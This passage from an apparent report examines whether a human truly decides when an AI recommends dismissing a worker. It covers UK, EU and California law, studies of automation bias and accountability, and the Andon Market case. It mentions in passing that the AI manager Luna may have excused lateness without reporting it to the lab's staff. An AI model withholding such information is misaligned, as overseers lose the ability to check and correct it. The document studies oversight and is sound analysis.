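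The Act also loosened the rule, so UK data protection law now permits many significant decisions, including dismissals, without any human involvement. The employer must inform the worker and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Unfair-dismissal law still applies, so an employer that dismisses someone this way may lose at a tribunal.

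The Act does not define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under the guidance, reviewers should not apply recommendations routinely. They need real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh the recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other factors. The regulator first wrote this for the older version of Article 22, but the idea of meaningful involvement comes from the same source, so the guidance remains a sensible reading of the new wording.

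California's privacy regulator went further and wrote a definition into its rules, which the state approved in September 2025. Human involvement requires a reviewer who does three things:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

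A business that makes a significant decision, such as a dismissal, without this human involvement must comply with the rules on automated decision-making from 1 January 2027. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as those for revenue or the number of people whose data they handle. As with Article 22, the rules do not apply when a person is properly involved in the decision.

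The definition is the most useful of the legal tests because a worker's lawyer could turn each part into questions for the decision-maker, such as what a score of 87 means, what else they read, and whether they have ever changed a result. The hospital administrator would be unable to answer the first question, although she had full power to keep the porter on.

The EU AI Act addresses the same qualities through rules on design and staffing. It classes AI systems intended for decisions on ending employment as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Article 26 requires employers that use these systems to assign oversight to people with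 the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment.

Complying with the AI Act would not prove that a person made the decision to dismiss. An employer could buy a well-designed system and train a supervisor to override it, but still let the system decide while she watches for faults. The Act makes it possible for a person to decide, but a separate rule has to require it.

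### When a person has to decide

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which applies to delivery, ride-hailing and similar platforms, provides that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". This covers self-employed couriers as well as employees. Platforms may use software to suggest closing an account, but a person must make the decision, even if the worker has consented to an automated one.

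The article also requires platforms to give their overseers the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or punishing them for doing so. The other laws require that overseers have this authority, but mostly let the employer decide how well to protect those who use it.

Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons for closing an account by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must answer the request in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. These rules would help the courier whose account was closed because his phone had broken a great deal, since a person would have to make the decision before he lost his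 income, and he could explain about the phone.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a state does so, a courier there generally cannot enforce it against a private platform, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The directive does not specify how much a person must do to "take" a decision. National courts could draw on the Uber ruling, because the requirement would add little to Article 22 if a symbolic click could satisfy it.

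### California's SB 947: solely and primarily

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which its author calls the No Robo Bosses Act. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Section 1526.7 of the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), makes it operative on 1 July 2027. Some accounts give a different start date, perhaps because most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed.

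The law covers private and public employers. It defines an automated decision system broadly, as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues "simplified output", including a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion. It excludes databases, calculators and spam filters. The definition appears to cover a chatbot that recommends dismissing a receptionist, even if the manager used it on her own phone.

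What the employer must do depends on how much it relied on the system.

| Reliance on the system | Rule for discipline and dismissal |
|---|---|
| Solely | Forbidden |
| Primarily | Allowed if a person corroborates the decision; the worker gets a written notice and may ask for a description of her data |
| Less than primarily | No duty to corroborate or give notice |

An employer may never use a system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as a worker's religion, or to predict that a worker will exercise her legal rights and then act against her for it.

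The statute does not define "solely" or "primarily". "Primarily" will cause more trouble, because most of the worker's protections depend on it. Suppose a firm selects workers for redundancy using a formula weighted 40% on an AI score, 35% on the manager's rating and 25% on length of service. The firm relies primarily on the AI if the word means the largest single factor, but not if it means more than half the weight. On a third reading, the firm relies primarily on the AI if the worker would have kept her job without the score, so the answer could differ between two people on the same list. A court will have to choose, and until then a cautious employer should assume that meeting any of the three tests counts as primary reliance.

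The employer is the first to judge how much it relied on the AI. If it concludes that it relied on the AI only a little, it sends no notice, and the worker may never learn that a system was used. The statute partly offsets this by shifting the burden of proof once someone shows in proceedings that the employer used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

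That rule seems to contain wording left over from an earlier draft. It applies when a system is used for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the rest of the sentence refers to disciplinary and termination decisions. A dismissal for lateness is disciplinary, so the rule should apply. An employer defending a redundancy, however, could argue that it neither disciplined nor deactivated anyone, so the burden of proof stays with the other side.

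### What it takes to corroborate

When an employer relies primarily on a system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The statute does not define "corroborate" either, but it lists material the person may use, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, samples of work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The person may instead use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output".

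SB 947 allows a reviewer to corroborate the system's output by checking the same data the system used, although corroboration ordinarily means finding independent evidence. This check is still worth doing, particularly with language models, which can miscount or invent an incident. If Luna had reported 17 late arrivals and the clock-in times showed seven, a reviewer who had those times would notice. But checking the same data will not reveal errors in that data. In the warehouse packer's case, a reviewer who used the outdated rota would find the same twelve late arrivals as the system and could truthfully report that she had corroborated them. A conversation with the packer would have exposed the mistake, but the statute does not require the reviewer to have one.

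If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. A manager cannot overrule the reviewer's finding, but may still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

The reviewer's power under SB 947 is limited to the evidence, though. The system's output can be accurate and complete even when dismissal is too harsh. Suppose a good worker was late six times in the month that her child was in hospital, and the system reports both the lateness and the reason. The reviewer can confirm every fact, so she has no ground under SB 947 for blocking the dismissal, even if she thinks any decent employer would have excused the lateness. California's privacy rules require more, because their reviewer must be able to change the decision itself.

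The worker receives a separate notice in plain language when she learns of the decision. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and state that she has a right to a description of her own data and that the employer may not retaliate. The notice need not include the recommendation or the reasons for the dismissal. Every lawful notice will state that a human reviewed the decision, so she cannot tell from it whether the reviewer spent two minutes or an hour on the file.

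The description of her data is more valuable. It must be "meaningful" and "objective", and it might show the packer that the system recorded her start time as eight. But she has to ask for it, and the statute sets no deadline for the answer and gives her no right of appeal if she finds the error. By comparison, the EU directive entitles a courier to reasons by the day he loses his account and to a reply within two weeks.

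### How the law became narrower

SB 947 is the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* lists practices SB 7 would have banned, including profiling workers for exercising their rights and collecting their data for undisclosed purposes. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill would require businesses to give notice when using even the most innocuous tools, without focusing on actual misuse. He also wanted to see first how well the new privacy rules worked.

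Employers had argued much the same. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups complained that the definitions in the 2025 bill would cover everyday software and that compliance would be costly. The law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) raised the problem of overlap again, warning that SB 947 would add significant duties "on top of the existing regulations". This objection has some force, because a large employer may have to apply both the privacy rules' test of human involvement and SB 947's test of corroboration to the same dismissal. The final law reduces the overlap by letting its notice replace similar notices under other state laws, but employers covered by the privacy rules must still follow those rules.

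The complaint that a broad definition covers innocuous tools is much weaker against SB 947. The bill's main duties apply only to employers that rely primarily on a system to punish or dismiss someone, which few people would call an innocuous use, so a broad definition does little harm.

Legislators removed several worker protections from the bill before passing it. Earlier drafts, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), required notice whenever a system assisted in a decision, so employers would not have had to judge how much they had relied on it. Workers could also have obtained a copy of twelve months of their data instead of a description, and could have sued for violations themselves. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. As late as June, the bill also covered deactivation, the closing of a platform worker's account, according to the California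 Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final version protects employees and mentions deactivation only in the rule on proof. Drivers whom a platform treats as self-employed may therefore get nothing from it, although automated account closures are among the clearest cases of dismissal without a human decision.

Two exemptions remain. A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways. Some aircraft and defence work is also exempt where federal requirements make the system necessary.

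### Five conditions

Together, these laws suggest that a dismissal should count as a person's decision only if their part in it meets five conditions. No single law contains all five.

| Condition | Where the law asks for something similar |
|---|---|
| She could refuse the recommendation, in practice as well as on paper | EU regulators' guidelines, UK guidance, California's privacy rules, Platform Work Directive, AI Act |
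| She understood what the output meant and how it could be wrong | California's privacy rules, AI Act |
| She examined the case, including evidence against dismissal | EU regulators' guidelines, UK guidance, California's privacy rules; SB 947 in a weaker form |
| She reached her own conclusion that dismissal was right | The Pintarich majority, Platform Work Directive |
| She did all this before the dismissal took effect | UK Act, Platform Work Directive, SB 947 |

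The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because checking every figure is not enough. SCHUFA is relevant here too, since someone who follows a score whenever it is high enough has let the score determine her conclusion. She can agree with the AI and still meet the condition, as long as she was open to disagreeing.

One person, or a panel that decides jointly, also has to meet all the conditions. Suppose an HR officer reads the whole file but can't refuse the dismissal, and a director who can refuse it sees only the worker's name. Between them they meet every condition, but neither has made the decision, because neither had both the knowledge and the power to make it. The director can rely on the officer's work, but she has to know enough about the case to choose. In the matrix for the mid-sized employer, the approver should therefore receive HR's findings and the worker's reply along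 with the AI's recommendation.

Many dismissals made without AI would also fail this list, because directors have long signed whatever HR put in front of them without making much of a decision themselves. But in those firms an HR officer did examine the case and reach a conclusion, so a human decision exists even if the wrong person signed it. When software makes the recommendation and the director signs without thinking, it may be that no human has examined the case and reached a conclusion.

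A dismissal can meet the conditions for a human decision and still be unfair. A manager who dislikes a worker can study the file, weigh the alternatives and dismiss him out of spite. The decision is entirely hers, and she should answer for it. Whether reviewers usually meet the conditions, and what records could prove it, are separate questions.

### Andon Market as an illustration

None of these tests governed the dismissal at Andon Market, because California's new rules did not yet apply. Employers in California can also generally dismiss people without giving a reason. The case still helps illustrate how the conditions work, though the published accounts contain too little detail to support a legal finding.

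Lab staff seem to meet three of the conditions easily. They could refuse the recommendation, they reviewed it before the dismissal took effect, and they almost certainly understood Luna's output, since they built the agent and their job is to study its failures.

It is less clear how well they examined the case, since no account describes what they read. Under SB 947, the clock-in times might have been enough to corroborate the lateness, but they could not corroborate the earlier formal conversations that the staff member reported. A reviewer would have needed to read notes of those conversations or speak to whoever conducted them.

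The evidence on the fourth condition is mixed. Petersson's remark that the lab would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision describes a veto, and a person who blocks only the worst recommendations leaves every other choice to the AI. If the lab worked this way, it supervised Luna's decision but did not make it, and it would struggle to satisfy a rule that a human must take the decision. But Petersson also called the dismissal warranted, which is a judgement about the merits. And if TechFeed is right that Luna also offered the option of a final written warning, somebody at the lab had to choose between the two, which requires more than a veto.

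The leading question reflects badly on the process, but it makes the dismissal more likely to count as a human decision. In the SCHUFA case, the bank drew on a score it had no part in producing. At Andon Market, a staff member influenced Luna's recommendation, which then influenced the staff member. The Next Web observes that every decision of consequence Luna has made so far followed a human prompt. If the staff member already thought that the employee should be dismissed, Luna's recommendation only confirmed a person's conclusion.

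The dismissal probably counts as a human decision under most of these tests. The main weakness in that conclusion is that nobody outside the lab can tell who made the decision. In Pintarich, one named officer gave evidence about what he had and had not considered, so the judges could examine his thinking. News Anyway mentions an employee who was Luna's main human contact, but no report connects her with the dismissal.

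## How people treat AI recommendations when they review them

A manager can have the file, the time and the authority to refuse a dismissal and still follow the AI without much thought. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong output despite evidence against it. HR would make one by approving the warehouse packer's dismissal based on twelve false late arrivals. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not report it. Lab staff at Andon Market may have made this error for months if they relied on Luna to report lateness that it was excusing.

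People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. Experiments have found both mistakes, but mostly in decisions about hiring, policing and public services, so the results may not apply directly to dismissals.

### A biased AI and equally good candidates

The most striking evidence of deference comes from a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). *No Thoughts Just AI* had 528 people in the United States screen job applicants for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each round a participant read five CVs and had four minutes to pick three applicants for interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated these four CVs about equally good. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, so anyone who left him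 out had to choose more applicants from one group than from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could set how strongly they favoured one group.

The estimates for high-status jobs were as follows.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White applicants | 74% | 75% |
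| White applicants only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Non-White applicants only | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate, and were only slightly less biased than the AI when it was extreme. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants than when they had no AI. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

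Following the AI was not a mistake in any single round, though. The four applicants were equally good, so the recommendation broke a tie, and the discrimination appears only in the combined choices. The experiment shows that an AI can decide a close choice, but not that people will accept a bad recommendation when the evidence against it is in front of them.

Choosing whom to make redundant is often a close decision. A manager who has to cut three of five people who have all done their jobs properly is in much the same position as these participants. Individual discipline is different because the file contains evidence about whether the worker did what the AI reports, and the manager can give a warning instead of dismissing him.

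The participants also earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and nobody's job depended on their choices. Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant. Excluding inattentive participants is sensible in an experiment, but inattentive reviewers at a firm still decide cases.

### Professionals who mostly went their own way

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much less deference when they tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, and each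 professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, or from a "fair" one, which did not. The researchers told those who received advice which AI it came from, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

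Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as much as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

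EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but the second is less certain because the generic AI alone would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time. The professionals mostly ignored the AI's recommendations, which weakened its bias but also lost most of its accuracy, just as choosing at random would have done.

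The gap between 90% and 55% overstates the difference between the two experiments. In the Washington experiment, little besides the AI's recommendation distinguished the qualified applicants. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed in age, education and income, and the professionals had just written down which traits they preferred. People may rely on an AI most when they have no view of their own. A line manager reviewing a dismissal usually has a view because she knows the worker, but a director with forty names on a list may not.

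### Advice that confirms a suspicion

Reviewers who have their own view face a different risk. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided which of several teachers should not have their contract renewed, a task close to dismissal. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had.

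In an experiment with 605 participants, advice from an algorithm was no more persuasive than advice from an expert. A second experiment with 904 people found the same. It also found that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, was about as strong for expert advice as for algorithmic advice.

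Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly through a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly treated thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, as benefit fraudsters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. Alternatively, the effect may be less reliable than it seemed in the second experiment.

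These results are reassuring about algorithms but less informative about deference in general. A reviewer who believes whatever anyone tells her would treat an algorithm and an expert alike, so comparing the two would not reveal her deference. She would still fail the legal tests that require her to reach her own conclusion.

*'Just like I thought'* reports a similar pattern among Dutch police officers, who followed the advice of a mock predictive policing system when it matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the advice did not make them trust it more. A manager who thinks a worker is a bad fit might likewise take an AI's recommendation to dismiss the worker as proof, and assume the AI has made an error if it recommends otherwise. The staff member at Andon Market questioned Luna's proposal of a verbal warning, but nobody is reported to have questioned its later recommendation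 of dismissal. This may be selective adherence, or the staff member may have known about earlier conversations that Luna had not recorded.

Reviewers did better in a study of real child welfare decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a Pennsylvania hotline where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though overruling the system could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The packer's reviewer had no comparable information until she spoke to the packer.

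### Does required oversight do harm?

Mixed results like these matter for laws that allow an AI system on condition that a person oversees it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can make things worse:

1. The policies answer worries about a flawed algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it.
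2. People cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.
3. The flaws therefore remain, but the algorithm now looks safe enough to adopt, and its makers and users can blame the overseer when it fails.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both for public approval.

Later research only partly supports the second premise. The Washington participants did not correct the AI's bias, and the European professionals did not single out the biased AI even after a warning. But the evidence from these two groups, like Green's own, comes largely from people who had little to check the advice against. The hotline staff, who had other information, caught some errors.

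An employer could also object that a reviewer need not be reliable to be useful. If she stops three of ten wrongful dismissals, three people keep their jobs. Green would answer that the firm might never have been allowed to use the system without her, and then there might have been fewer wrongful dismissals to stop. That answer is strongest where the law allows AI only with human involvement, as the EU's platform rules do. Where an employer may use the system without a reviewer, as UK data protection law now often permits, an imperfect reviewer is better than none, provided she is not blamed for the system's design.

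Proving that a particular reviewer deferred to the AI is also hard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires some idea of the correct, unbiased outcome, and people disagree about what that is in matters such as fairness in hiring. It suggests that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove automation bias. An expert can tell a tribunal that reviewers often defer under certain conditions, but an approver who says she agreed with the AI may still be telling the truth.

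### Why reviewers defer

One reason is anchoring, in which a number or suggestion pulls a later judgement towards it. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled three proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled nine proposed about eight. An AI's recommendation is probably harder to set aside than a dice roll, because it is usually relevant.

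The point at which reviewers see an AI's recommendation can affect how often they agree with it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who first wrote down a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Writing the answer first made them more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Similarly, a manager who wrongly decides to dismiss someone before seeing an AI's milder recommendation could stick to her decision.

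Reviewers also have to do more to justify rejecting a recommendation than accepting it. Suppose an AI recommends 100 dismissals, 90 of them justified. A reviewer who approves them all is right 90 times and never has to explain herself. A second reviewer studies each file and rejects 16 recommendations, eight of them wrongly. She is also right 90 times, and she cuts wrongful dismissals from ten to two. But she has to defend all 16 rejections, and anyone who looks only at accuracy will see no benefit from her work.

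A reviewer who rejects recommendations to dismiss workers also makes mistakes that are easier to see than those of a colleague who accepts them. A worker she wrongly spared may be late again next week, but nobody learns how a wrongly dismissed worker would have done. Loyalty to the employer adds to the pressure to accept. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from their experiment, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer who thinks this way will not refuse a recommendation if she believes management wants it.

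A heavy workload makes a score attractive because it takes a second to read, while a file may take an hour. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased reliance on automated advice. The four-minute limit in the Washington experiment gave participants about a minute for each qualified applicant, similar to the time available in real screening. Because every participant had the same limit, the experiment cannot show how much of their deference was due to time pressure.

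Finally, reviewers often lack the information they need to disagree with the AI. The European professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot learn which recommendations to distrust. The professionals also asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

The evidence that training helps is modest. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of medical decision software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on the software more than novices or experts did. A short course could leave managers more confident without teaching them to spot errors. In the University of Washington study, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, of the kind used in bias training. They chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype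 up to 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

### Does being accountable make reviewers more careful?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students worked on a simulated flight with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for something narrower, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. RAND likewise reports that accountability for performance or accuracy lowered automation bias, while greater skill with AI did not reliably do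 so.

A firm that judges its reviewers by how quickly they clear files is holding them accountable for the wrong thing. But students in a laboratory may respond to a warning about accountability that professionals have learned to ignore. In a study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, so formally naming a manager as accountable may not change how she reads a file. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

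In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, value accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than about the result.

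When people have to explain a decision to an audience and know what it wants, they tend to give it that. If they learn of the audience only after deciding, they defend what they have already done. The approver at the mid-sized employer would therefore think better if she knew from the start that an independent person might hear an appeal. If she is first asked for reasons a month after the dismissal, she will mostly justify it.

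Lerner and Tetlock distinguish process accountability from outcome accountability. Under process accountability, the person hearing the appeal asks the manager who approved the dismissal what she read, whether she spoke to the worker and why she rejected a warning. Under outcome accountability, he asks whether the dismissal held up in court or whether the team's figures improved. The manager can't control a court, so outcome accountability encourages her to choose whatever will be easiest to defend if things go badly, and following the AI is easy to defend. Under process accountability, she can still open every document and tick every box without considering any of them, so the person hearing the appeal has to ask about her reasons as well as her steps.

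None of this early research involved language models, but it suggests that accountability helps only people who can still change their minds.

### Explaining a decision that somebody else made

Some employees have to answer for AI decisions that they can't easily change. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (July 2026) draws on a field study that Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić reported in full in *‘Let Me Explain’* (2025). They followed loan officers at a German bank, recruiters at a consumer goods company, and seed sorters at a biotechnology company. In each workplace, an AI tool had taken over a decision that these experts used to make. They could not easily overrule it but still had to present the result to customers or managers.

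The bank's system approved or rejected loans by itself and gave the loan officers a few bullet points of explanation. These sometimes made little sense, such as an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no other loans. The officers did not want to admit that they were confused, so many gave reasons familiar from their old work, such as a weak credit history, even when the AI had not used them. The researchers call this masking. Customers often noticed that the reasons did not match their finances, and some moved to another bank.

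The officers were accountable in that a customer could demand an explanation, but only after the decision was fixed. As Lerner and Tetlock would predict, the officers responded by defending it. A line manager who has to tell a worker about a dismissal she could not refuse is under the same pressure, and the results could be worse, because a worker who is given an invented reason may prepare an appeal against the wrong one.

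Mayer and colleagues identified four responses: masking, showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. Where experts could learn what their audience needed and adapt their explanations, people understood the AI's decisions better and were more willing to accept them. That is good for the experts' authority, but people can also accept a decision that is wrong. For example, a tactful manager could persuade the packer to accept a dismissal based on an outdated rota.

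The study relied on observation and interviews, including 70 interviews and informal conversations at the bank, so it shows how people respond but not how often they respond in each way. Being refused a loan also differs from being dismissed, because a rejected borrower can try another bank the same afternoon, while a dismissed worker has to find another job.

### Do managers feel less responsible?

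MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* claims there is growing evidence that AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for their decisions. An experiment by the consultancy BCG's research institute and Emma Wiles of Boston University offers some support. More than 1,200 managers reviewed work that contained errors. Some read that an AI "employee" had produced it and others that an AI tool had, but the work was identical, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). Rework's *You Put Your AI Agents on the Org Chart. Accountability Quietly Dropped* describes the participants as HR and finance professionals, so they are similar to the people who would review a dismissal.

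BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers who thought the AI was an employee found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* adds that these managers were 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves, and that one participant's colleagues routinely blamed an AI called Kevin for errors.

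Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes the AI workers as scapegoats. But the experiment compared two ways of describing an AI, so it does not show that managers feel less responsible with AI than without it. It is relevant to Andon Market, where Luna had a name and a manager's role and wrote in the first person. If the effect carries over, describing Luna as a boss could have made the lab's own staff review less carefully.

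People may also behave worse when an AI lets them avoid saying exactly what they want. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the dice rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12–16% asked for honest reports, and the rest didn't have to tell it to lie. Similarly, a manager can ask an AI whether a worker is "really the right fit" without telling it to recommend dismissal, though misreporting dice rolls is very different from judging someone's work.

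### Whom observers and workers blame

Experiments on blame have mostly used decisions other than dismissal, such as hiring, driving and medical treatment. None of those described here asked people who had lost their jobs, and the one involving Dutch teachers came closest to studying a dismissal.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, 2022) compared reactions to sex discrimination in hiring by an algorithm and by a person. Across eight studies, people were less outraged by the algorithm because they did not think it was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. An employer could therefore gain from telling the public that "the system" chose whom to dismiss.

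When a person and a machine share control, people may blame the person more. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes that both a human driver and an automated one could have prevented, and participants blamed the human more. This gives some experimental support to the idea of the moral crumple zone. It also fits with Bigman's result that an algorithm deciding alone attracts less anger than a person would, since adding a reviewer gives people someone to be angry with.

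How much blame reviewers get may depend on whether they followed the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to each assess a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted the advice were less likely to be held liable than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for an unusual treatment did not similarly reduce the chance of being held liable.

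If people judge managers in the same way, a manager who wants to dismiss someone for lateness would look bad later if she overruled an AI that proposed the usual warning. She can avoid this by pressing the AI until it recommends dismissal. By the time Andon Labs dismissed the employee, Luna was recommending dismissal, whether or not anyone at the lab had thought of this.

Workers seem to object to algorithmic decisions even when they don't suspect prejudice. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 in a large organisation. People considered a personnel decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the same one, because they assumed that the algorithm had ignored their circumstances. The packer would have been right to assume this, and she would want to know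 why nobody asked what time she was supposed to start.

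## How to show that a human made the decision

Even if the packer's employer did ask about her hours, it would have to prove that it did if she took the case to a tribunal, possibly months later and after the approver had left. The employer also has an interest in claiming that a person decided. Canada Employment & Human Rights Law, a law-firm blog, warns that a challenge will raise the question of whether a real and meaningful review took place.

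One way to weigh evidence is to ask how likely it would be to exist if nobody had thought about the case. A signature is weak evidence, because an approver can sign without reading any of the file. A note that a packer's shift had moved from eight o'clock to nine is much better evidence, because somebody must have looked beyond the AI's output to learn it.

### What a signature leaves out

A signature or a click proves that someone using the approver's account accepted the recommendation at a certain time. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found employers relying on little more than this in hiring. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked candidates by hand. But these employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop busy managers from relying too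 heavily on the scores.

The ICO gives the example of a tool that sorts candidates into red, amber and green. A manager is trained to review every score, but she only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one and may have studied the green candidates properly. Evidence that a manager was trained, or that she reviewed other cases well, therefore doesn't prove that she reviewed a particular dismissal. Workers with the worst scores are probably the most likely to get only a glance.

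An organisation's general assurance that it checks AI output is also weak evidence that a human made the decision. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI use, and the ICO's findings in hiring are a good reason to doubt them.

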